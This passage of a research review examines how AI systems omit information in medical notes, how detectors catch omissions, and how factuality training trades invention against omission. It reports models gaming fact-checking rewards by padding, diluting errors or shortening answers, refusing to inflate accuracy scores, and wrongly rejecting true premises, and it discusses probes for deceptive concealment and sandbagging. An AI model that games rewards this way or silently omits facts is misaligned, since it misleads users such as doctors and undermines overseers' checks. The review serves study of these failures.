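| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
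| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When asked about completeness, the yes/no judges flagged many more notes, including nearly a third of the clean ones. No version was good enough to use on single notes.

A Gemini model showed the same gap between omissions and other errors. But one of its versions detected about 20% of notes with omissions while flagging at most 3.6% of clean ones, so the weakness on single notes depends partly on the model. The GPT judge ran with reasoning switched off, which the Gemini model could not do, so the two are hard to compare directly.

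Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite another experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of other errors. The texts and task were different, so this is only weak evidence that omissions aren't inherently harder for every reader to notice.

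### Why rewording, voting and optimisation failed

Some obvious remedies help only a little, as the table shows. Asking the judge eight times instead of once improved paired discrimination on omissions by 0.036 on average. Telling it to check completeness and having it give a score each added a little over 0.05.

The wording of the prompt had a similar effect. The prompt for one judge already in commercial use included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not improve paired discrimination, which went from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an explicit instruction to report omissions raised the figure to 0.556. Detection on single notes rose from 13.1% without the line to 25.6% with the new instruction, while the false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. This is an improvement, but the judge still produces too many false alarms for the number of omissions it detects.

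Fox and colleagues also tried GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples, analyses the mistakes and rewrites the prompt. In the main test, they used it on a holistic judge, which assesses the whole note at once. The best rewrite changed paired discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations that GEPA had not used. A rewrite of a different judge, which checked individual facts, looked better during the search but scored 0.023 worse on the new consultations.

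However, the search was flawed because it ran the judge with reasoning switched off and a short limit on its answer. One of the prompts GEPA wrote instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one, which it had little room to do. With reasoning on, the same prompt became one of the two best detectors in the study, so prompt optimisation, which failed here, might have succeeded if the search had allowed reasoning.

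### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Both detectors that worked use enumerate-then-check, which replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of narrow ones, such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?"

One detector is a pipeline. A model first lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes weak or repeated facts and grades the rest by severity, and the judge then looks for each remaining fact in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. The other detector is the prompt from GEPA, which does all of this in a single call with reasoning and flags any note it scores below 10 out of 10.

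| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note, roughly a tenth as much as the pipeline when each consultation has only one note. But a doctor who gets a score of 9 still has to reread the note to find out what is wrong, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

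These rates are a large improvement, but most omissions still go undetected. When most notes have no omission, even a low false-alarm rate also produces many false alarms. Suppose 15.4% of 1,000 notes contain an omission, as in the audit of three commercial scribes, and that the benchmark's rates hold. The single prompt would then catch about 57 of the 154 flawed notes and wrongly flag about 52 of the other 846. The pipeline would catch about 38 and wrongly flag about 23.

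The rates do not carry over directly to real notes from the commercial scribes. Only 55.8% of the notes with no confirmed error scored 10, so flagging everything below 10 would have produced false alarms on the other 44.2%. Anyone using the single prompt would have to choose a new threshold based on their own notes. Both methods also do badly when a restatement of the fact remains elsewhere. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases, and the pipeline caught none.

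Part of the improvement comes from having a list of facts. On a smaller set of pairs, giving a holistic judge the list raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. With reasoning, the judge scored 0.670 without the list and 0.699 with it. A pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786, so the separate verdicts seem to matter more than either the list or the reasoning.

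The detector also caught more omissions when it applied the rule about critical facts to those verdicts than when it averaged them. At the same rate of false alarms, the rule detected 20.6% of omissions, while a threshold on the average detected 7.6%. One missing fact out of 38 hardly changes the average, so clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission still covered 92.9%.

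The pipeline may have had an unfair advantage because it resembles the method that Fox and colleagues used to build the benchmark. But a simpler fact-checking recipe with different prompts did about as well, which suggests that the result isn't specific to the pipeline. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best holistic judge gave different verdicts, and agreed with the pipeline every time without knowing which system had produced which verdict. An independent test would still be valuable, because the physician co-wrote the paper and Fox works at Composo, whose own production judge was among those tested.

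The pipeline has the opposite weakness to the holistic judges. Its paired discrimination was 0.795 for omissions but only 0.661 for added or altered content, while the best holistic judge scored 0.634 and 0.939 respectively. This makes sense, because a list of facts from the transcript has no entry for invented content in the note. The pipeline can still detect an altered fact, since the original version is missing from the note. The single prompt did better than the pipeline on added and altered content (0.978) and worse on omissions (0.670).

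None of this tests whether a model accepts a false premise. If a patient wrongly says during the consultation that she is allergic to metformin, a checker that judges notes against the transcript could count a note as incomplete for leaving the allergy out.

### Does attention explain the blind spot?

The same weakness appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models given an original document and an edited copy could identify what was missing. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, models found inserted text with F1 scores between 86.2% and 99.5%, depending on the type of document, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average for deleted text. This task requires no judgement about importance, so disagreement over what matters can't fully explain why models miss omissions.

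*AbsenceBench* proposes that models miss deleted text because of how attention works. As a model processes a word, it compares a "query" from that word with "keys" from the words in its input, and takes more information from those that match. An inserted sentence has keys, but a deleted one has none, so the model has nothing to attend to at the gap. One result supports this explanation: models did much better when the researchers put a placeholder wherever text was missing.

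The placeholder result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because marking where text was removed would make the task easier for any reader, whatever the mechanism. In principle, a model could also find an omission without a marker, by attending to each sentence of the original and searching for its counterpart in the copy. Enumerate-then-check has the model do something similar in words, which may be why it helps. Thinking for longer seems to be an inefficient way to make this comparison. Reasoning models often produced about three times as much text as the document contained and still did poorly.

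Oddly, the models did worse when fewer passages were missing, possibly because a copy with many gaps reads less smoothly and so contains more clues. If so, omissions would be harder to detect in practice, where a fluent note may lack only a single fact.

Placeholders can't detect gaps, because inserting one requires already knowing where the gap is. A fixed template can help detect some gaps, because an empty section is easy to spot, but a section that has been filled in can still be incomplete. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, Patil and colleagues, 2026) examines summaries of software bug reports, each of which had to describe the steps to reproduce the bug, the actual behaviour and the expected behaviour. In a sample of Llama 3.2's summaries, 47.9% of the sections lacked information and 12.3% contained something made up.

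Nirujan and colleagues call both problems hallucination. They trained a detector to find faulty summaries and name the type of error. The best version scored 0.84 out of 1 on the naming task, but that score averages over the types, so it doesn't show how well the detector finds missing information. They also planted the errors themselves, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

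### Learning what matters from clinicians

Enumerate-then-check still depends on a model's judgement of which facts are important. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) instead learns which facts are important from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. Its data contains 2.9 million sentences from patients' notes, covering 5,000 hospital stays. For each sentence, GPT-5-mini judged whether the clinician's summary of the stay included its content. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict those judgements.

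To check a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the patient's notes by how likely a clinician would be to include it. A language model then searches the summary for the top 100 sentences, and OmitEHR reports those the model can't find. Each summary costs between 3 and 13 cents to check.

For 25 hospital stays, two clinicians reviewed ten possible omissions per summary from OmitEHR and ten from a system that used an LLM judge to rate importance. They did not know which system each one came from.

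| | OmitEHR | LLM judge of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 28.4% | 6.8% |

OmitEHR was clearly better, but the clinicians often disagreed, and half of its confirmed omissions were supported by only one clinician. Each candidate omission also came with a short AI-written explanation, which may have influenced the clinicians' judgments.

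The review measured how many of the reported omissions were real, not how many real omissions OmitEHR found. It may miss many, because its top 100 sentences included only 52% of those that matched the clinician's summary, and it never checks sentences outside the top 100. Some of these may repeat facts already in the top 100, so it could miss a smaller share of facts than of sentences.

Because OmitEHR learns from clinicians, it will rank important information low if they tend to leave it out. It also learns only what belongs in a general summary of a hospital stay. It might rank poor kidney function highly for the metformin patient, but it can't take into account that the doctor is choosing a new drug.

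### Do lie detectors notice omissions?

Another approach is to look for signs of deception in the model's activations, usually by training a probe on true and false statements or on honest and deceptive answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some probes presented as deception detectors are effectively trained to detect lies. The definition of lying in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) excludes omissions, as the traditional one does.

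We expect such a probe to miss most omissions. When a model accidentally leaves out the patient's kidney function, it states nothing false, and the process behind the omission may not resemble lying. The probe is more likely to work when a model conceals something on purpose, and nearly all the available evidence concerns that kind of deception.

Probes for deception have given mixed results. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found that probes which were almost perfect on instructed deception were mostly near chance on unprompted deception, which misled through omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented detail. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in AI agents. With a threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the falsification probe detected 56.8% of cases,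 compared with 35.9% for a combined detector of all three behaviours. Most of the deceptive examples involved falsification, so the strong results are little evidence of how well probes detect concealment.

Matching the probe to the type of deception seems to help. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes using instructions to be honest or to deceive in a particular way. On a test where models deliberately underperformed, a general probe had an AUROC of 0.518, barely above chance, while the best specialised probe reached 0.657 and probes trained on concealment did especially well. But the researchers picked the best probe after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose one in advance might not do as well.

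Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, come closest to comparing the failures discussed here. They trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, expecting fabrications to be the easiest to detect. No probe was consistently best, and their ranking changed with the test and the model layer. However, all the probes were tested on other kinds of deception, such as a model denying that it knows the user's gender. The study shows that the training examples affect how well a probe works, but it doesn't show whether a probe trained on fabrications detects omissions.

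A direct test of whether a lie probe detects ordinary omissions would use answers in which a model accidentally leaves out an important fact that it can state when asked. If the probe scored those answers no higher than complete ones, we could be fairly confident that it doesn't detect such omissions. The studies above did not include this test.

### Which detector finds which failure?

The figures in the table are paired discrimination scores from Fox and colleagues' benchmark. The other entries follow mainly from how each method works.

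| Detector | Confabulation | Premise acceptance | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | Yes, if the evidence is available | Only if the answer states the false premise and the evidence outranks the user | No |
| Semantic entropy | If the invention varies between answers | Only if the model adds details that vary | Only if some of the answers include the fact |
| Testing presuppositions | No | Yes, if the checker lists the premise and judges it correctly | No |
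| Paired prompts | Only if the framing causes it | Yes, if the model answers correctly without the framing | Only if the framing causes it |
| Holistic LLM judge | Good (0.79–0.94, including altered facts) | Untested | Poor (0.50–0.63) |
| Enumerate-then-check pipeline | Weak (0.66, including altered facts) | Untested | Better (0.80), but misses most omissions in single notes |
| OmitEHR | No | No | Finds some, but the share is unknown |
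| Lie probes | Only if the model represents the claim as false | Untested | Probably not, if the omission is accidental |

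## Does training a model not to invent make it leave more out?

To discourage invention, developers let a model write many answers, score each one with a claim checker that detects invented content, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. But the checker evaluates only what an answer states, so the model can raise its score by stating less.

Suppose a competent answer to a question must contain 20 facts. A "full" answer contains 15 of them and five invented claims. A "short" answer contains six of them and nothing else. A "padded" answer contains the same six and 14 true statements that aren't required.

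| Answer | Claims | Correct claims | Required facts included | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 | 15 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Short | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Padded | 20 | 20 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and it is highest for the full answer. A reward for precision alone gives the short and padded answers a perfect score, and so does an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 for an answer without errors and 0 for any other. A reward for the number of correct claims favours the padded answer, which has the most.

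### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B to write long factual answers. The researchers first had the model write ten answers to each question and fine-tuned it on the most precise one. This raised its precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the average number of correct claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

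They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

> *R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number that a checker can support using web searches. *W* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and *λ* and *μ* set the weights of the last two. The table shows the results of leaving terms out or changing the weight on detail. The win rate is how often another judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

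| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

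The paper's main result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision with 23% more correct claims, comes from the model rewarded for precision and relevance. The weight on detail was set to zero, so the extra correct claims did not come from rewarding detail.

Even the reward for precision alone increased the number of correct claims, although such rewards tend to shorten answers, according to the paper. The 1 in the denominator may partly explain the increase, because it gives error-free answers a higher score when they make more claims: 1/2 for one claim, 6/7 for six and 20/21 for 20. In the example above, the padded answer would get the highest precision reward (0.95, against 0.86 for the short answer and 0.71 for the full one).

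The researchers also found padding. When they rewarded precision and detail but not relevance, both measures rose, but the judge preferred the new answers only 36.9% of the time. The model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney, said that details were hard to find, and added many correct facts about immigration law. Including relevance in the reward reduced the padding, but the padding returned when the researchers raised the weight on detail to 0.1.

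The study shows that a model can become more precise and more detailed at the same time. It had no list of what each answer should contain, so it doesn't show whether omissions became rarer.

### How models game a penalty for invention

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes two ways that models exploit a penalty on the share of false claims. One is dilution, in which the model adds harmless true claims to lower that share. If two of ten claims are false, adding ten true ones cuts the rate from 20% to 10% without correcting either error. The other is conservatism, in which the model writes shorter answers to avoid the penalty.

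The Baichuan team tried to prevent dilution by merging claims that mean the same thing and giving more weight to those closest in meaning to a sentence in the answer. Merging should stop a model from padding with paraphrases. The weights may be less effective against padding with irrelevant claims, because those also resemble the sentences they came from.

To keep the model from becoming too conservative, the team made the penalty rise with the answer's score on its medical task, which ranges from 0 to 1. Under the report's formula, less than 1% of the penalty applies at a task score of 0.75, half at 0.85 and about 99% at 0.95. The model therefore has to learn to give good answers before the penalty has much effect.

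When errors are common, this can give a higher reward to an answer with a lower task score. If 30% of an answer's weighted claims are false, the total reward is about 0.65 at a task score of 0.95 but 0.75 at a task score of 0.75. This should matter much less at the error rates in the report.

The method cut the share of claims that the checker refuted from 4.68% to 2.45%. The model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate training comparison, a fixed penalty reduced false claims by a similar amount but severely lowered the medical score.

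### Rewarding a checklist

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether fewer inventions mean more omissions, in *From Refuse to Richness*. They gave each question a checklist of required and optional points, which two AI models drafted and a third merged. They then trained two small models with several rewards, keeping the rest of the training the same.

In the table, the coverage score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on the required points. An answer is "fully supported" if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentences. The last column gives a rough estimate, calculated from the paper's figures, of how many answers would be fully supported if training had changed only their length and each sentence were as reliable as before.

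| Model | Reward | Coverage | Factual sentences | Fully supported | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 0.459 | 16.0 | 21.4% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | Support only | 0.334 | 11.7 | 41.2% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | Support and coverage | 0.480 | 23.0 | 25.8% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | Coverage only | 0.546 | 36.0 | 9.7% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No training | 0.364 | 19.4 | 20.6% | – |
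| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support only | 0.163 | 8.6 | 51.2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support and coverage | 0.457 | 17.3 | 49.9% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Coverage only | 0.528 | 34.5 | 14.9% | 6% |

Rewarding only support made both models leave more out. Coverage fell by about a quarter in Qwen and by more than half in the DeepSeek model. Writing less could explain almost all of the DeepSeek model's improvement in support, but the calculation behind this treats errors as independent, which they probably aren't, so it is only a guide.

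The trade-off was avoidable. When the reward also included coverage, the DeepSeek model produced nearly as many fully supported answers (49.9%) with almost three times the coverage. Both models improved on both measures compared with before training, although Qwen's gains were small.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their checklists from what the model already knew. They had the original model answer each question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported claims that seemed important.

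Their reward combines recall and precision on the checklist with a truthfulness score for all the claims in the answer. If a checklist has 20 facts and an answer gets 12 right, 3 wrong and leaves out 5, its recall is 12/20 = 0.6 and its precision is 12/15 = 0.8. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B on two benchmarks of long answers.

| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision |
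|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | 0.685 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 0.793 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.672 |
| Both, equally weighted | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.704 |

Rewarding only truthfulness nearly halved recall on LongWiki but slightly increased it on LongFact. The combined reward improved recall and precision on both benchmarks.

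Recall on these benchmarks is usually the number of correct claims divided by a fixed target, such as 32, so it may not reveal the loss of one important fact. The training checklist contains only facts that the original model stated at least once in eight attempts, so training on it could make a model mention a patient's kidneys more reliably, but not if the model never mentioned them before.

### Fewer false claims, as many true ones

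Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, reduced invention without a checklist. Their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, uses a verifier model to compare the whole answer with documents from the web. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one.

Training with this reward cut the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, and nearly all of the reduction was in false claims. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, even though the reward should favour short answers, since even "I don't know" earns a 1.

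On short questions, the average share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, mainly because the model declined to answer more often. The paper's figures imply that on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model gave about two fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it gave about five fewer correct answers and 22 fewer wrong ones. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

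The training also used a KL penalty, which grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the original model. This penalty probably kept the answers from becoming too short. When the researchers made it too weak, the model earned its reward with brief, uninformative answers.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also used an all-or-nothing reward for long answers, but without a KL penalty. On questions about supplied documents, their MiMo-7B model gave fully accurate answers 82.3% of the time, up from 35.0%, while its claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Correct claims fell from about 12.1 to 5.9, making up roughly three-quarters of the reduction. The reward subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with little information, but a single false claim lowered it by a full point.

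The KL penalty may explain much of the difference between the two results, but the tasks also differed. Most of Qwen's original claims in the biographies were false, so a more cautious model had many errors to remove. About 85% of MiMo's original claims about the documents were correct, so cutting claims was much more likely to remove something true. Summarising a patient's record is closer to MiMo's task, so a more cautious model could leave out true information about the patient.

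Even in the biographies, an unchanged number of correct claims doesn't guarantee that the same facts survived. A model could drop a fact the reader needed and add a less useful one without changing the count.

### Moving along the trade-off curve or improving it

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that eliminating errors on factual questions will make models less useful as long as they can't reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model may be unable to do this. If a model is 75% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

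They simulated a model that answers every question and gets 25% wrong. To bring its errors down to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. This assumes that its confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. At 0.85, the top of the range they found for realistic factual questions, the model would still lose about 28% of its correct answers. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95.

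A developer can always reduce a model's errors by making it abstain more readily, but the model then gives fewer correct answers too. This moves it along its existing trade-off curve between correct answers and errors. Improving the curve means getting more correct answers at the same error rate, and Yona and colleagues want researchers to show this before they claim progress.

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) allows that comparison. A common method called knowledge probing trains a model to refuse questions that it previously got wrong. The paper's alternative, VeriFY, trains the model to answer a question, ask itself a related one, and then answer the original question again. The model abstains if its two answers to the original question conflict. The table gives results on trivia questions for the version of VeriFY whose error rates are closest to those of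 knowledge probing.

| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | No training | 58.5% | 40.8% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | Knowledge probing | 46.6% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | VeriFY | 49.3% | 13.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No training | 77.0% | 22.0% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | VeriFY | 70.5% | 6.6% | 8.0% |

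With VeriFY, the smaller model gave roughly three more correct answers per 100 questions and the larger model six more, at about the same error rate. This improved the trade-off between errors and correct answers, but both models still refused many questions they had previously answered correctly.

### Does demanding completeness increase invention?

The checklist experiments in *From Refuse to Richness* also tested whether training a model to leave less out makes it invent more. Rewarding only coverage roughly doubled the length of the answers and lowered the share that were fully supported, from 21.4% to 9.7% in Qwen and from 20.6% to 14.9% in the DeepSeek model.

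However, both figures are higher than the length of the answers alone would predict. The models may have written more sentences without the individual sentences becoming less reliable. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, but a reader still has more false statements to catch.

In the study by Li and colleagues, the checklist reward alone lowered precision by about one point on the two benchmarks in the table and by about five points on a third benchmark. The drop may have been small because the checklists contained facts that the model had already generated correctly. Wang and colleagues took their checklists from stronger models, so these may have included facts that the smaller models had not learned and had to guess. No experiment has compared the two kinds of checklist directly.

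The Baichuan-M3 report describes a similar problem with the company's previous model, which was trained using medical checklists. Once the model did well on the common criteria, training encouraged it to add rarer clinical details, which could earn more points but were more likely to be wrong. In a comparison of training methods for the newer model, rewarding only the medical task raised the hallucination rate to about 8%, while the team's combined method lowered it to about 3.5%.

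Rewarding a model for general quality can also make it invent more, perhaps because judges like detail. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a judge's quality ratings, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training on preferred answers increased the share of answers with noticeable factual errors in five of seven models. Neither experiment isolates the effect of rewarding completeness, because people and judges also favor style and confidence.

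Training a model against both fabrication and omission seems to reduce fabrication without causing many more omissions. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about long records of user behaviour. Its training penalised fabrication and omission and rewarded completeness. Fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5% and completeness stayed at about 91.5%, though missed or incomplete answers increased slightly.

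There is less clinical evidence. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, to 57. Revising summaries with feedback from a detector reduced the number to 22 and produced the best human ratings for quality. Clinicians may include things they know that are missing from the source, so a model that imitates their complete summaries could learn to add unsupported details, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

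*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares two models that write instructions for patients leaving hospital. It gives examples of omission and hallucination from both but doesn't estimate how often either occurs. In radiology, *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* (2026) finds that turning a set of findings into a written report can remove true findings along with false ones. This result doesn't show what effect demanding completeness has.

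None of these three studies ran a direct clinical test, which would mean giving one model the same records with and without an instruction to include every relevant fact, then counting both inventions and omissions.

### Declining openly and omitting silently

A reward that only penalizes false statements is the same whether a model admits it is unsure about something or leaves it out. For example, a model that isn't sure how the metformin patient's kidney function affects the choice of a new drug gets the same reward for saying so as for not mentioning kidney function.

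The abstentions on short questions were explicit. But a model usually gives no sign when it drops a claim from a long answer, although Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their model sometimes stated its uncertainty about particular facts.

Even open refusals can make an accuracy score misleading. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* counts a refusal to write a long answer as fully accurate, because it contains no claims. On one set of biography questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy by this measure rose from 5.0% to 44.0% after training. Human reviewers found that the trained model refused to answer about 30% of the questions, so refusals could account for most of the gain.

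Other measures count a statement of uncertainty as an omission. *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* acknowledges that its labels don't distinguish between findings that a report calls absent, calls uncertain or never mentions. A report that says pneumonia is possible would therefore get the same pneumonia label as one that doesn't mention it.

Yona and colleagues propose that models keep uncertain claims and state how uncertain each one is. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, abstaining on all of them avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 correct answers. Hedging all 100 keeps the correct answers and warns the user that any of them could be wrong. Part of the benefit comes from redefining a hallucination as a confident error, since a hedged falsehood is still false. A model that hedged every answer equally would also not help users decide which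 ones to check.

Hedging could still prevent some omissions, because it lets the model include a doubtful fact without stating it as certain. It can't help if the fact never comes up while the model is writing. A checklist reward could encourage hedging by giving partial credit when an answer includes a required fact but marks it as uncertain. The checklist rewards above don't give this credit.

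## Does training a model to reject false premises make it reject true ones?

A model could get a perfect score on a test made up only of false-premise questions by telling every user that they are mistaken. The problem would show only on questions with true premises. Suppose the doctor asks, "What should I prescribe instead of metformin, since it was stopped because of her kidneys?" Both premises are true. A model that replies "Her kidneys were not the reason" is over-correcting, and the doctor may ignore her kidney problem, which matters most for the new prescription.

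Wang and colleagues, who pointed out that many test sets contain too many false premises, measured both sides in August 2026. They used four benchmarks that include both kinds of question:

- Cancer-Myth, questions from patients and relatives that a language model wrote from 994 cancer myths and doctors verified
- (QA)², real search-engine queries
- CREPE, questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations
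- Syn-QA², questions built from a database by swapping names, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small open-weight models. They compared asking the question alone with several methods meant to make a model more likely to challenge premises. In one, they added a warning to the prompt to look for errors. In another, they asked the model whether the question contained a false assumption and, if so, to explain the mistake. They also tested several pipelines that list the question's presuppositions and check them before answering. Finally, they optimised the prompt with GEPA, the prompt-rewriting program from the study of medical notes, once using only false-premise questions and once using both false-premise and true-premise questions.

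A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5. For a false premise, 1 means the answer ignored or reinforced the error, and 5 means it clearly corrected the error. For a true premise, 1 means the answer wrongly called the premise false, and 5 means it simply answered the question. The table shows Gemini's average scores on Cancer-Myth without supporting documents, calculated from the paper's figures. The last column assumes that 13% of questions have a false premise.

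| Method | False premises | True premises | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just ask | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Warn about errors | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
| List presuppositions and fact-check each | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| List presuppositions and write feedback on the question | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| Ask whether any assumption is false | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Prompt optimised on false premises | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
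| Prompt optimised on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

When asked whether any assumption was false, Gemini fully corrected 92% of the false premises, but it also rejected the premise in 94% of the questions where it was true. Most methods showed this trade-off on all four benchmarks, though its size varied a lot. When Gemini had all the available documents for the search queries in (QA)², the feedback method raised full corrections from 85% to 92%, while normal answers to true-premise questions fell only from 99% to 96%.

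### Unverified does not mean false

Wang and colleagues trace most of the problem to fact-checking. To test this step alone, they gave the checkers presuppositions that people had labeled true or false. The table shows how often the checkers judged them correctly.

| Checker | Evidence | Cancer-Myth, false | Cancer-Myth, true | Syn-QA², false | Syn-QA², true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 93% | 32.8% | 92.3% | 74.0% |
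| Gemini 3 Flash | Web search | 96% | 31.0% | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | All documents | 96% | 12.9% | 96.7% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 97% | 22.4% | 96.0% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Four passages | 94% | 42.2% | 95.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 96% | 15.5% | 92.3% | 26.0% |

A checker that called every premise false would score 100% on false premises and 0% on true ones, so the high scores on false premises mean little by themselves. Gemini scored 93% on false premises and 32.8% on true ones, an average of about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

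A checker is also more likely to wrongly reject a question with several presuppositions, because it can make an error on each one. The doctor's corrected question has at least four. If a checker accepts each true presupposition 76.3% of the time and its errors are independent, it accepts all four only about a third of the time.

Wang and colleagues think the checkers reject whatever they can't verify. Evidence can support a presupposition, contradict it or leave it open. The patient's record contradicts the supposed allergy, but it leaves open whether she took metformin once or twice a day, so it gives no reason to object if the doctor mentions a twice-daily dose. But the researchers' prompt let the checkers answer only "true" or "false". In one pipeline, the next prompt stated that the question contained false presuppositions, so the model wrote its answer without being told of any doubt.

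Some of the results fit this explanation. Documents that don't mention a premise could make it look less credible, and Gemini accepted fewer true premises on Cancer-Myth with four passages (26.7%) or all of them (25%) than with none. But four passages helped Llama, and the study didn't test the explanation directly, because the checker could never answer "not established".

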